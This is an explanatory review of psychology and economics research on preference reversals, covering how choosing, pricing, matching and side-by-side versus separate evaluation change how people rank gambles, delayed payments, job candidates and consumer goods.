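| $-bet or $4 | P-bet or $4 | Diagnosis | Share of sorted reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $-bet | Takes the $4 | Circular preferences | 10.0% |
| Takes the $4 | Takes the $4 | $-bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| Takes the $-bet | Takes the P-bet | P-bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| Takes the $4 | Takes the P-bet | Both mispriced | 18.4% |

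People overpriced the $-bet in 84 percent of these reversals (the second and fourth rows combined). "Overpriced" here means only that the price is too high to fit the person's choices. Tversky and colleagues didn't claim that the choices show what people truly want, and someone who trusted the prices more could equally say that people undervalue the $-bet when they choose.

The experimenters also replaced the payment scheme. They would pick one pair and use a random device to decide whether the participant played the bet she had chosen or the bet she had priced higher. Someone whose answers agree is certain to play the bet she prefers, while someone who reverses in either direction has an even chance of playing each bet. A person who violates independence might want that even chance, but she could get it either through the usual reversal, choosing the P-bet and pricing the $-bet higher, or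 through the opposite one. She therefore has no reason to favour one kind, yet people made the usual reversal in 45 percent of all answers and the opposite one in 4 percent.

Most of these participants played for imaginary money. In a control group, 15 percent of people were to be paid real money under the scheme, and the results were no different. Cubitt, Munro and Starmer later used the scheme with real payment for everyone and found much the same pattern.

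This is a good answer to the claim by Karni and Safra (1984), in *"Preference Reversal" and the Theory of Choice Under Risk*, that no experiment could overcome the difficulty they described. They may be right that no payment scheme can reveal the exact cash value that someone who violates independence places on every bet. But an experimenter can learn that the scheme isn't causing the imbalance without knowing those exact values.

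### Sooner and later payments

Tversky and colleagues repeated the experiment with payments that differed in date rather than risk, offering a smaller sum fairly soon or a larger sum later. People often chose the sooner payment but put a higher price on the later one. The experimenters sorted these reversals in the same way and again found that most came from overpricing, this time of the later payment.

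Regret over an unlucky draw can't explain preference reversals involving delayed payments, because the promised payments are certain. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) uses this point to support a different explanation, in which people's valuations become distorted when an option is hard to compare with money. A long-shot bet is harder to compare with a sure sum than a near-certain bet is, and the paper applies the same reasoning to delayed payments. This explanation also attributes the reversals to pricing, but gives a different reason for the distorted prices.

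All the delayed payments in the 1990 experiment were imaginary, which may matter more here than it did for the gambles. Braga describes a 1994 experiment in which Bohm offered finance students and bank employees 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months or 1,200 in fifteen months. When the payments were imaginary, between 62 and 81 percent of those who chose the sooner payment priced the later one higher, and fewer than 15 percent of the others reversed. For 32 students bidding in a real auction, the figures were 15 and 18 percent, so reversals were rare and about equally common in both directions. Knowing about finance didn't remove the reversals by itself, since the people with imaginary payments knew about it too, but nobody had tested whether real money alone would remove them for people without that knowledge.

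### Objections to the sorting method

The method can classify a reversal only if the sure amount falls between the two prices, which happened in about half of the cases. This is more likely when the prices are far apart, as they can be when the $-bet is priced very high. Overpricing may therefore be more common among the classified reversals than among those left out.

Another objection is that the method assumes that every answer is accurate. Imagine 100 people who overprice the $-bet and whose true preferences rank the sure amount first, the P-bet second and the $-bet last. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of slipping in each choice involving the sure amount, we expect 9 of them to take the $-bet over the money by mistake but correctly take the money over the P-bet. The method would classify those 9 as having circular preferences. The 10 percent that Tversky and colleagues classified this way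 could therefore be almost entirely slips. But slips at that rate couldn't make 65.5 percent of a group with mostly circular preferences appear to overprice the $-bet.

Noise in the prices is a bigger problem. Suppose a person values the P-bet at $3.80 and always states that price. She values the $-bet at $3.70, but the price she states is equally likely to be $1.70, $3.70 or $5.70. Her prices for the $-bet are right on average, but one time in three she says $5.70. If the sure amount is $4, the method then records a reversal caused by overpricing. Because the method is applied only to people who have already reversed, it selects the occasions on which her price was too high.

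This example explains how the label "overpriced" could appear without any general tendency to overprice, but not why one kind of reversal is so much more common than the other. Someone who values the $-bet at $3.90, with the same scatter in her prices, would choose the $-bet and price it below the P-bet one time in three. If there were as many people like her as like the person in the example, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, rather than 45 percent against 4 percent. A noise explanation needs errors that differ between choosing and pricing in a more specific way.

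Alós-Ferrer, Granic and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, looked for evidence of noise in how long people took to choose. People took significantly longer over choices that ended in a reversal than over others, as one would expect if they found the bets hard to tell apart. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain the times by a combination of noisy evaluations and overpricing. This keeps the 1990 diagnosis but makes it harder to estimate what share of reversals is due to overpricing.

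## Why would the way of answering change how much each feature counts?

If people overprice long-shot bets, the prize must count for more when they name a price than when they choose. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic built a general model on this idea in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. Each feature of an option has a weight, and the weight depends on the response mode. For an option with two features, x and y,

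value in task t = aₜ × f(x) + bₜ × g(y).

The functions f and g measure how good each level of a feature is and stay the same in every task, but the weights aₜ and bₜ can change. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so choice and matching agree whenever that ratio is the same in both. If the ratio changes, a person can reverse her ranking of two options without changing her view of how good each level is.

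### Lives against money

Slovic reproduces a problem that Tversky, Sattath and Slovic used to test the model. Participants read that about 600 people die in traffic accidents in Israel each year and that the ministry of transportation is considering two safety programmes.

| | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

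Programme X saves 70 more lives than Programme Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each additional life. Someone should favour X if they would pay more than that to save a life, and Y if they would pay less.

When people chose between the options, 67 percent picked X. Other groups answered by matching, with one of the four numbers missing, and only 4 percent of their matches favoured X.

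The model can produce this disagreement within one person. Suppose she counts each life as worth $1 million when she chooses. The 70 extra lives are then worth $70 million to her, which is more than the extra $43 million, so she picks X. When she matches, she counts each life as worth only $300,000. The extra lives now justify spending an extra $21 million, so she fills in $33 million as the cost of X. Since X really costs $55 million, her match implies that she prefers Y. (The two values of a life are invented.)

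Different people did the choosing and the matching, but if the groups were at all similar, 67 percent and 4 percent can't both be accurate measures of the same preferences.

The model allows the weights to change in any direction, so by itself it doesn't predict which programme should do better in which task. Two further ideas supply the predictions, one about the units of the answer and the other about which feature people consider most important.

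### Answers in the same units

A feature tends to count for more when it is in the same units as the answer, an effect called scale compatibility. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky give two reasons to expect this in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* (1990). Converting a feature into different units takes extra mental work, which may reduce its influence. A question about dollars may also draw people's attention to whatever is already in dollars. They compare the effect to the way a stove with four burners in a square is easier to control when its knobs are also in a square rather than in a row.

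Nobody has an independent way to measure how compatible a feature is with an answer, so the idea could become circular. Slovic and colleagues avoid this by changing the units of the answer and checking whether the weights change as predicted.

In the first test, 77 Stanford students saw the 1986 market value, in billions of dollars, and the 1987 profit rank of each of twelve large companies. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the others predicted its rank by that value. Both groups were predicting the same thing, so they should have put the companies in the same order.

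The students who predicted dollars gave the 1986 market value 64 percent of the combined weight of the two facts, while those who predicted ranks gave it 32 percent. Chevron had the higher market value in 1986, and Dow Chemical had the better profit rank. On average, the students who predicted dollars put Chevron above Dow, and those who predicted ranks put Dow above Chevron. In a second test, 258 people predicted students' results in a history course from a grade in one other course and a class rank in another. The effect was in the same direction but smaller.

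These predictions have right answers, and the Stanford students could win $75 for being the most accurate. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people being unsure what they want.

To apply the idea to bets, Slovic and colleagues use a version of the model in which people multiply the features. A person ranks bets by P × Xᵏ, where P is the chance of winning and X is the prize. The larger the exponent k, the more the prize counts. (Taking logarithms turns this into a sum like the one above, with a weight of 1 on probability and k on the prize.)

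Consider a P-bet with a 35 in 36 chance of $4 and a $-bet with an 11 in 36 chance of $16. The P-bet's probability is about 3.2 times as high, and the $-bet's prize is 4 times as large. The person ranks the $-bet higher if 4ᵏ is more than about 3.2, which requires k to be above 0.83. Suppose her k is 0.75 when she chooses and 1 when she names prices. She then makes the usual reversal:

| | Sure amount she would find equally good in a choice | Price she names |
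|---|---|---|
| P-bet | $3.85 | $3.89 |
| $-bet | $3.29 | $4.89 |

She overprices the $-bet by $1.60 and the P-bet by only 4 cents. The P-bet's prize is nearly certain, so its price needs almost no reduction for the odds, and changing the weights hardly affects it. The model therefore explains why most mispricing happens with $-bets. Slovic and colleagues report that when researchers estimated the exponents separately for 179 people, 87 percent had a higher k in pricing than in choice.

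The exponents describe the reversals but don't show that units cause them. A more direct test is to offer prizes that aren't money. Slovic and colleagues gave 248 students at the University of Oregon six pairs of bets, three with cash prizes and three with prizes such as holidays, and asked them to choose between the bets in each pair and to price each bet. One of the non-cash pairs offered an 89 percent chance of a one-week pass to all the cinemas in town or a 33 percent chance of a one-month pass.

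The students chose the P-bet about as often for cash prizes (63 percent of the time) as for non-cash prizes (66 percent). Their prices changed much more, with the P-bet priced higher 33 percent of the time for cash prizes and 54 percent for non-cash prizes. The usual reversals fell from 41 percent with cash prizes to 24 percent with non-cash ones. This fits scale compatibility, which predicts that the kind of prize will affect prices but not choices. Scale compatibility also allows for some remaining reversals, because people can still work out roughly what a cinema pass is worth in dollars.

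There were only three pairs of each kind, though, and the reversal rate ranged from 29 to 51 percent across the cash pairs and from 16 to 30 percent across the others. The pairs also had different odds, and one compared a cinema pass with a dinner for two, so the particular bets may account for part of the drop.

Prices might also differ from choices because people price options one at a time. Slovic and colleagues tested this with delayed payments. In the original version, 169 students chose the sooner, smaller payment 74 percent of the time but priced it higher only 25 percent of the time. Another 184 students rated each payment's attractiveness from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it. They chose the sooner payment 75 percent of the time and rated it higher 76 percent of the time. Since people also rate options one at a time, seeing each payment alone can't explain the reversals here. It may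 matter more for features that are hard to evaluate without a comparison.

### The most important feature

Scale compatibility doesn't explain the road-safety results. It implies that people who fill in a missing cost will give money more weight and lean towards Programme Y, while people who fill in a missing number of deaths will give lives more weight and lean towards X. Some people filled in costs and others filled in deaths, yet the matches overwhelmingly favoured Y.

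Tversky, Sattath and Slovic explained the results by the prominence effect, the tendency of the most important feature to count for more in choice than in matching. Most people presumably consider lives more important than money. When they choose, they can take the programme that saves more lives, which is easy to do and to justify. When they match the programmes by filling in a missing number, they have to decide how much money makes up for a given number of deaths, and they can't work that out just from believing that lives matter more.

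The idea came from experiments Slovic published in 1975. People first matched pairs of options, such as baseball players described by batting average and home runs, so that the two were equally good. In a later session, they chose between the matched options. If their matches had been accurate, neither option should have had an advantage, but people tended to choose the one that was better on the more important feature.

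Fischer and Hawkins tested the two explanations together in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993). People compared pairs of options with two features, such as price and quality. They were more likely to prefer the option that was better on the more important feature when they chose between the options, or said how strongly they preferred one, than when they matched the options or put a money value on each. Results for ratings fell in between.

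The ratings are the most useful results for separating the two explanations. When people state a value in money, scale compatibility predicts that price will count for more than in choice. If quality is the more important feature, prominence predicts that quality will count for less than in choice, so the two explanations agree. But neither a choice nor an attractiveness rating is in units of price or quality, so scale compatibility doesn't explain why the results of those two tasks differed.

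Fischer and Hawkins explain this by strategy compatibility. Choosing the better option encourages simple qualitative reasoning, such as going by the most important feature, while giving an amount encourages people to weigh the features against each other. To say how strongly they prefer an option, people first decide which one they prefer, which may be why these answers resembled choices.

The ratings of delayed payments don't fit this pattern so well, since they agreed almost perfectly with the choices. Perhaps people consider neither the date nor the amount clearly more important. That would reconcile the ratings with the explanation, but it also shows that the explanation relies heavily on knowing in advance which feature is prominent.

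Slovic describes a 1993 experiment in which people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also said how much money each improvement was worth to them. Forty-one percent chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic and his co-authors had predicted this, because people can give nobler reasons for choosing clean air. However, computers have familiar market prices and clean air doesn't, so prominence may explain only the choices.

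Prominence and scale compatibility may both contribute to the reversals with bets. Slovic and colleagues had 200 students evaluate twelve pairs of bets by choosing, pricing and matching. For the matching, some students filled in missing probabilities and others filled in missing prizes. Six pairs had small prizes, and the other six had prizes about 25 times as large. The table shows how often the answers favoured the P-bet.

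| | Choice | Filling in probabilities | Filling in prizes | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 71% | 72% | 50% | 29% |
| Large prizes | 80% | 74% | 48% | 56% |

Scale compatibility explains the difference between the two kinds of matching. Students who filled in probabilities gave the odds more weight and favoured the P-bet, while those who filled in prizes gave the money more weight. Nothing else about the task changed, so this is some of the clearest evidence that the units of the answer affect how much each feature counts.

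A choice is expressed in neither unit, so on this explanation students who were choosing should have favoured the P-bet at a rate between those for the two kinds of matching. Instead, they favoured it about as often when choosing as when filling in probabilities. Slovic and colleagues concluded that probability is also the more prominent feature of a bet. In the usual experiment, prominence would then push people towards the P-bet when they choose, and scale compatibility would push them towards the $-bet when they name prices. These opposing effects could help to explain why the reversals are so common and so hard to remove.

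They admit that they reached this view after seeing the results. In 1988, two of them had seen no reason to think probability was more important than money. Earlier studies do provide some separate support, since they found that probability dominates people's ratings of bets too.

If people price bets using P × Xᵏ with a fixed exponent, multiplying both prizes by 25 should not change which bet they price higher, because both values grow by the same factor. Yet the share of prices that favoured the P-bet rose from 29 to 56 percent. Either the exponent depends on the stakes, or people price large bets in some other way.

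### Starting from the prize

The oldest explanation for overpriced $-bets is anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from the prize and lower their price too little. Anchoring could also explain other cases of scale compatibility. For example, a student who has to predict a market value in dollars can start from last year's market value, but a profit rank gives her no such starting point.

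Slovic and colleagues tested whether the effect needs a numerical starting point by asking people for predictions that didn't involve giving a number. They showed 78 Stanford students pairs of students from the history-course study. In each pair, one had the better grade and the other had the better class rank. Half of the participants predicted which student would get the higher grade in history, and half predicted which would get the higher class rank. Those predicting the history grade picked the student with the better grade 56 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for those predicting class rank.

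Neither group had a number to adjust, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. But the difference was smaller, at 7 percentage points, compared with 16 when people predicted actual grades and ranks. This suggests that anchoring adds to the effect when people have to give a number, though the comparison is rough because the earlier participants came from a different university.

Slovic reports more direct evidence of anchoring from Schkade and Johnson's computer experiments. People seemed to start from the prizes when pricing bets and from the probabilities when rating bets. If compatibility determines where people start, anchoring is one way scale compatibility works, and evidence for one needn't count against the other.

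### Distorted answers or different calculations?

In Goldstein and Einhorn's expression theory, the distortion comes later, after the person has decided how good a bet is. She judges how far the bet's utility lies between the utilities of its worst and best outcomes, then picks the point the same fraction of the way along the answer scale.

Suppose that a person's utility for an amount of money is its square root. A 30 percent chance of $100 has a utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is 30 percent of the way from the worst outcome to the best. She therefore names a price 30 percent of the way from $0 to $100, or $30, even though a sure $9 would be just as good. An 80 percent chance of $25 has a higher utility, 0.8 × 5 = 4, so she chooses it over the first bet, but she prices it at only $20. If she rates the bets from 0 to 80, she gives them 24 and 64, which agrees with her choice. Her prices reverse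 the order because the top of the price scale is each bet's own prize, while the rating scale has the same top for both bets.

Mellers and colleagues tested this using the 36 gambles that students had rated or priced. They converted each average price into a position between the gamble's worst and best outcomes, and each average rating into a position on the rating scale. According to expression theory, a gamble that is further along one scale should also be further along the other. The results did not fit this prediction, because the price positions depended mainly on the probability of winning, while the rating positions also depended on the prize.

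The test may have put expression theory at a disadvantage. Mellers and colleagues showed the students the best and worst gambles in the whole set and told them to rate the others relative to those two. Students who did so would have compared each gamble with the rest of the set, whereas expression theory assumes that people compare a gamble with its own best and worst outcomes. Slovic objects more broadly that the theory can accommodate reversals but doesn't predict the variety of compatibility effects found in other experiments.

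In the change-of-process theory of Mellers and colleagues, people add probability and prize when they rate a gamble but multiply them when they price it. In the version of contingent weighting that uses exponents, people multiply in both tasks and only the weights change. Both theories allow for the experiment's result that people rated a 94 percent chance of $3 higher than a 5 percent chance of $56.70 but priced it lower. Mellers and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern that a change of weights can't produce.

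Mellers and colleagues compared two increases in the prize, from $3 to $9.70 and from $17.50 to $56.70. Both multiply the prize by about 3.2, but the second is much larger in dollars. In the exponent model, raising k makes every increase in the prize count for more by the same factor, so if the first increase counts for more than the second in one task, it must also do so in the other. The researchers used the order of the average answers to work out how much each increase counted relative to the other. The first increase counted for more in prices, but the second counted for more in ratings. They found a similar switch for probabilities. One would expect this if people who rate gambles add up the features, because the absolute size of an increase would then matter more to them.

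The result is good evidence against the exponent model as an account of ratings. It doesn't refute every form of contingent weighting, since Tversky, Sattath and Slovic also proposed a more general model in which the features' values can change along with their weights. For gambles with a single prize, that model includes the change-of-process theory as a special case. The general model is consistent with the result because it is so flexible, but it doesn't predict when people will change how they value or combine the features.

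Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that adding also has implausible consequences. Someone who always added would rate a 90 percent chance of winning $0 as more attractive than a 10 percent chance of winning $0. Their theory is about how people rate and price gambles, so it doesn't by itself explain why company predictions depend on the units, or why people choose one road-safety programme but favour the other when matching.

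### Where people look

All of these theories involve how people process the features, so researchers have tried to observe this. In Schkade and Johnson's experiments, people uncovered each number on a screen by moving a mouse over it. They spent a larger share of their time on the prizes when they priced bets than when they chose between them, and Slovic reports that this shift appeared mainly when their preferences reversed.

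Moving a mouse takes effort and may change what people look at. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, used a camera to track the eyes of 24 people as they made 100 choices and set 100 prices. The participants made the usual reversals. Kim and colleagues fitted exponents like the k above, which averaged 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for prices.

People's gaze shifted in the same direction. In an average choice, people looked at the probability of the bet on the left of the screen 4.3 times and its prize 3.9 times. When they set a price, they looked at the probability 6.1 times and the prize 6.7 times.

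Choosing differs from pricing in more than its units, however, so the shift could have another cause. In *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021) therefore compared pricing with ranking, which does not require naming an amount of money. Thirty students named selling prices for 120 bets, while another 29 ranked the same bets in groups of six. Both groups then chose between the bets in pairs.

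Students who priced the bets put the $-bet higher 69 percent of the time but chose it only 29 percent of the time. Those who ranked the bets put the $-bet higher 25 percent of the time and chose it 33 percent of the time, reversing the usual imbalance. During the evaluations, the pricing group looked at the prizes 1.42 times as often as the probabilities, compared with 0.73 times for the ranking group. When choosing, both groups had a ratio of 0.85.

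The screen also showed students one bet at a time when they priced and six when they ranked. To check whether this explained the result, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues repeated the analysis using only consecutive looks at the same number, which leaves out movements between bets. The difference between the groups remained.

This is good evidence that asking for a price makes people look more at the prizes. It doesn't show that looking at the prizes makes them count for more, even though Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the study as a causal test. They varied the task and measured gaze and answers. A person may look at the prize more because she already gives it more weight. Having to type an amount in euros could also affect her gaze and her price separately. Kim and colleagues recognise that gaze may be a cause of the weights or only a sign of them.

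If gaze caused the reversals, one might expect people who look more at the prizes to reverse more often. Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two, although they had few participants and nearly all of them reversed often. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had thousands of individual answers, and the balance of a person's gaze didn't predict which would be reversals.

They did find a small link with overpricing. Using a separate set of choices, they estimated each student's certainty equivalent for each bet and subtracted it from the price the student had named. On average, students overpriced the $-bets by €4.41. Each additional look at the prize went with another 3.4 cents of overpricing, or about 30 cents for a typical bet, and each additional look at the probability went with almost as much. It is hard to see why looking at the poor odds of a $-bet would make someone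 ask more for it, unless attention of any kind raises a bet's value. Alternatively, some bets may be hard to price, so people both look at them for longer and make larger mistakes.

An earlier experiment by Johnson, Payne and Bettman, which Kim and colleagues describe, also suggests that gaze can reflect difficulty. When the experimenters wrote probabilities as awkward fractions such as 399/456, people spent a larger share of their time looking at the probabilities but made more reversals. So more time spent looking at a number doesn't always mean that it has more influence on the answer.

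To test whether gaze affects the weights, an experimenter would have to change where people look without changing the question. Kim and colleagues suggest making people look equally at probabilities and prizes. If this led people to name lower prices for the $-bets and reverse less often, gaze would be at least part of the cause.

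## Why do rankings change when options are judged side by side instead of one at a time?

In *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) had people take the part of a homeowner arguing with a neighbour over the money from a vacant lot between their houses, and judge possible settlements. One gave the homeowner $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people saw both settlements and said which was more acceptable, 75 percent picked the one that paid them $600. When they rated the acceptability of each settlement separately, 71 percent rated the equal split higher.

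People who compared the settlements could see that the equal split would cost them $100, while those who saw the $600 settlement alone could see only that the neighbour was getting $200 more. Bazerman and colleagues concluded that people care a great deal about how they do compared with others when they judge a single outcome, and more about their own payoff when they choose between outcomes.

In this experiment, some people picked a settlement and others rated one, so the kind of answer changed along with the evaluation mode. Scale compatibility can't explain the result, because neither answer was in dollars. Prominence might explain it, if people consider their own payoff the most important feature.

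Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, removed this ambiguity by asking everyone for a salary. He had 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the last two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates, and the rest saw only one. Hsee and colleagues give the average salaries the students would pay:

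| | 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 programs, grade average 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The $2,000 advantage in the first row could be due to chance, but the change between rows is too large for that. Most of the change came from the more experienced candidate, whose salary was $6,400 lower when students saw that candidate alone.

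### What one number tells you

Hsee argues that the students knew what a good grade average was but not how many KY programs a good programmer writes. To check this, he asked those who had seen only one candidate to rate how clear an idea they had of each, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programming experience.

Evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether a feature's value is good or bad without a comparison. According to the evaluability hypothesis, a feature that is hard to evaluate has little effect when people see an option alone. When they see two options together, they can at least tell which is better on that feature and by how much, so it counts for more. The comparison adds much less weight to a feature that is easy to evaluate.

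If the better grades are worth $6,000 of salary in both modes, the averages in the table imply that the 60 extra programs are worth $8,000 to students who see both candidates and only $100 to those who see one. The hypothesis therefore also predicts the direction of the reversal. The option with the advantage on the hard-to-evaluate feature should do better side by side.

People can understand a number perfectly and still find it hard to evaluate. A traveller knows what $50 is, but in an unfamiliar country she may not know whether it is a good price for a hotel room. What she lacks is knowledge of what other rooms cost. Hsee and colleagues describe three cases that differ in how much of this knowledge people have, using two business-school applicants with admission test scores of 610 and 590:

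- If evaluators know only that higher scores are better, they have no basis for calling either score good or bad. They give both applicants a middling evaluation, so a graph of evaluations against scores is almost flat.
- If they know a neutral point, such as an average score of 600, they consider 610 good and 590 bad. If the average is 500, they consider both good and hardly distinguish between them. The graph looks like a step at the neutral point.
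- If they know the best and worst possible scores, they can place any score between them, and the graph slopes upwards all the way. It is steeper when the range is narrow, so the same 20 points matter more on a scale from 550 to 650 than on one from 400 to 800.

These are simplifications, since people who know nothing about a test will still guess from other tests they have taken.

Hsee and colleagues tested the three cases on 294 students. Each student rated one foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college, from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. The score was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Some students knew nothing about how others scored, some knew the average was 1,250, and some knew the worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400. The table shows the average ratings.

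| What the students knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

The results fit the three cases well. Students given no information rated the highest score only 0.71 points above the lowest, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who knew the average clearly distinguished only between scores below it and scores above it. Those who knew the range distinguished all four scores, and their ratings rose by 5.26 points from the lowest score to the highest.

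The flat first row resembles the result of a 1992 study that Hsee and colleagues describe, in which people said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. Separate groups considered 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds a year, and offered on average $80, $78 and $88. Few people know whether 20,000 is a large number of birds to lose this way. Frederick and Fischhoff later found that quantity affects people's valuations much more when the same person values several quantities.

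### Switching the reversal on and off

If evaluability causes these reversals, changing what people know about a feature should create or remove them, and Hsee did both. In one study, 98 students considered two televisions whose tags rated their "clarity" and "warranty". The first scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and the second scored 40 and 18. At first the students knew only that higher numbers were better. They offered more for the clearer television whether they judged the televisions side by side or one at a time, although the difference in separate evaluation could have been due to chance.

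Hsee then told the same students that the warranty rating was the length of the warranty in months. Those who saw both televisions still offered more for the clearer one, but those who saw only one now offered more if it had the longer warranty. The difference in offers under separate evaluation was again not significant, but the change between joint and separate evaluation was.

In the other study, he removed a reversal. He asked 202 students what they would pay for two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had 0.003 percent distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01 percent. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but only half knew that distortion in most CD changers ranges from 0.002 to 0.012 percent.

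| | 5 discs, less distortion | 20 discs, more distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, saw both | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, saw one | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, saw both | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, saw one | $222 | $177 |

Among students who didn't know the range, the ranking of the two machines reversed between joint and separate evaluation. Students who knew the range offered more for the better-sounding machine in both types of evaluation.

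The range mattered mostly to students who had no second machine to compare, as the hypothesis predicts. In separate evaluation, the better-sounding machine went from $44 behind to $45 ahead. Besides making the distortion level easier to evaluate, the range told students that the difference between the machines was large, about 70 percent of the distance from the best on the market to the worst. But that information should have helped the better-sounding machine in joint evaluation too, where its advantage grew only from $24 to $36.

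Hsee uses these two studies to argue against an explanation that extends the idea of prominence, in which the most important feature counts for more whenever people see options together. Learning the usual range of distortion made the reversal disappear, even though it shouldn't change whether people consider sound quality more important than capacity.

### When less looks better

Each of these pairs involves a trade-off, so either ranking could be reasonable. For example, someone might sensibly hire the programmer with better grades. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) looked for reversals in pairs where one option was simply better than the other.

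He asked 69 students to imagine buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, leaving it partly empty. The other put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so the ice cream rose above the rim. In a second study, 98 students saw drawings of ice cream at its actual size, with no measurements. This time the larger serving exactly filled its cup, and the smaller one overfilled its cup.

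Another 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces, plus eight cups (two broken) and eight saucers (seven broken). The larger set therefore had seven more intact pieces. The table shows the average amounts students would pay.

| | Larger, seen alone | Smaller, seen alone | Larger, seen with smaller | Smaller, seen with larger |
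|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream with measurements | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream at actual size | $1.80 | $2.23 | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |

In all three studies, students who saw only one option would pay more if it was the smaller one, while those who saw both would pay more for the larger. Hsee calls the first result the less-is-better effect. He suggests that people who see an option alone compare it with whatever reference is at hand. They can't easily tell whether 7 ounces is a generous serving, but they can see that it overfills the cup. They may not know whether 31 is a good number of intact pieces, but they know that a set with broken pieces is defective.

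The reference can also be a whole category of products. Hsee asked 83 students to imagine a gift from a friend. Half imagined a $45 wool scarf from a shop whose scarves cost between $5 and $50, and the others imagined a $55 wool coat from a shop whose coats cost between $50 and $500. On a generosity scale from 0 to 6, the students rated the giver of the scarf 5.63 and the giver of the coat 5.00. Hsee didn't test the gifts side by side. This is a weaker case than the dinnerware because a scarf might be more useful than a coat, although usefulness shouldn't affect how generous it is to spend $45.

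The dinnerware and ice-cream studies are striking because one option dominates the other, which means that it is at least as good in every respect that matters and better in at least one. With the programmers, people could reverse their ranking by giving more weight to grades and less to experience. No such change can make seven ounces of ice cream worth more than eight ounces of the same ice cream, as long as people give the amount any positive weight and ignore the cup. To get the reversal, we have to suppose that people gave weight to something that shouldn't matter, such as how full the cup looked. (One could say that broken saucers are a nuisance to throw away, but the students who saw both sets didn't pay less for the larger one.)

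Nobody in these studies knowingly preferred less to more. Each person's answer was reasonable given the option they saw. People shown the larger option offered less than people shown the smaller one, but as Hsee points out, only the experimenter could compare the two groups and see the mistake.

Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, propose instead that people average the items in a bundle when they see it alone and add them up when they compare it with another. Listing a job at a small credit union alongside one at Goldman Sachs could then make a CV less impressive by itself but more impressive beside another CV. If each intact piece of dinnerware is worth 1 and each broken piece 0, the larger set has a total of 31 and an average of 0.78, while the smaller has a total of 24 and an average of 1, so averaging also favours the smaller set. However,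 switching from averaging to adding changes the ranking only when the bundles contain different numbers of items, so it doesn't explain the reversal for the programmers, whom the students judged on the same two features.

### The replication

In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated the gift study, the first ice-cream study and the dinnerware study with 403 people. They preregistered their plan, recording it before they collected the data. They measured each effect as the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers.

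The less-is-better effect appeared in all three studies. It was larger than Hsee's for the gifts (0.99 compared with 0.70) and smaller for the ice cream (0.32 compared with 0.74) and the dinnerware (0.76 compared with 0.97). The results were weaker for people who saw both options. They valued the larger serving of ice cream more, but the effect was 0.33, compared with Hsee's 0.92. For the dinnerware, the effect was 0.09, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.23, so they may have valued the two sets equally.

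People therefore undervalue the larger dinnerware set when they see it alone, but it is no longer clear that they rank it above the smaller set when they see both. This is odd, because one would expect the preference for the larger set to be obvious. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk about the replication, suggests that the supposed mechanism may be wrong. If comparing the sets draws attention to the seven additional intact pieces, people should pay more for them. Perhaps people who see both sets still dislike the broken pieces enough to offset the value of the additional intact ones.

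This weakens the dinnerware study as evidence for the evaluability hypothesis more than it weakens the hypothesis itself. The replication didn't include the experiments with exam scores and CD changers, which are better tests because they changed what people knew about a feature and kept the options the same.

### Could evaluation mode explain the gamble reversals?

In the standard gamble experiment, people choose between bets they see together and price bets they see one at a time. Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, asked what happens when people see the bets the same way for both tasks. They used high-variance gambles, whose payoffs are widely spread like those of a $-bet, and low-variance gambles, which are more like P-bets. People either picked a gamble to play or named minimum selling prices.

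In both tasks, people favoured the high-variance gambles when they evaluated the gambles separately and the low-variance ones when they evaluated them in pairs. The usual reversal disappeared, and Schmeltzer and colleagues concluded that preferences depend on whether people can compare the options, whatever kind of answer they give.

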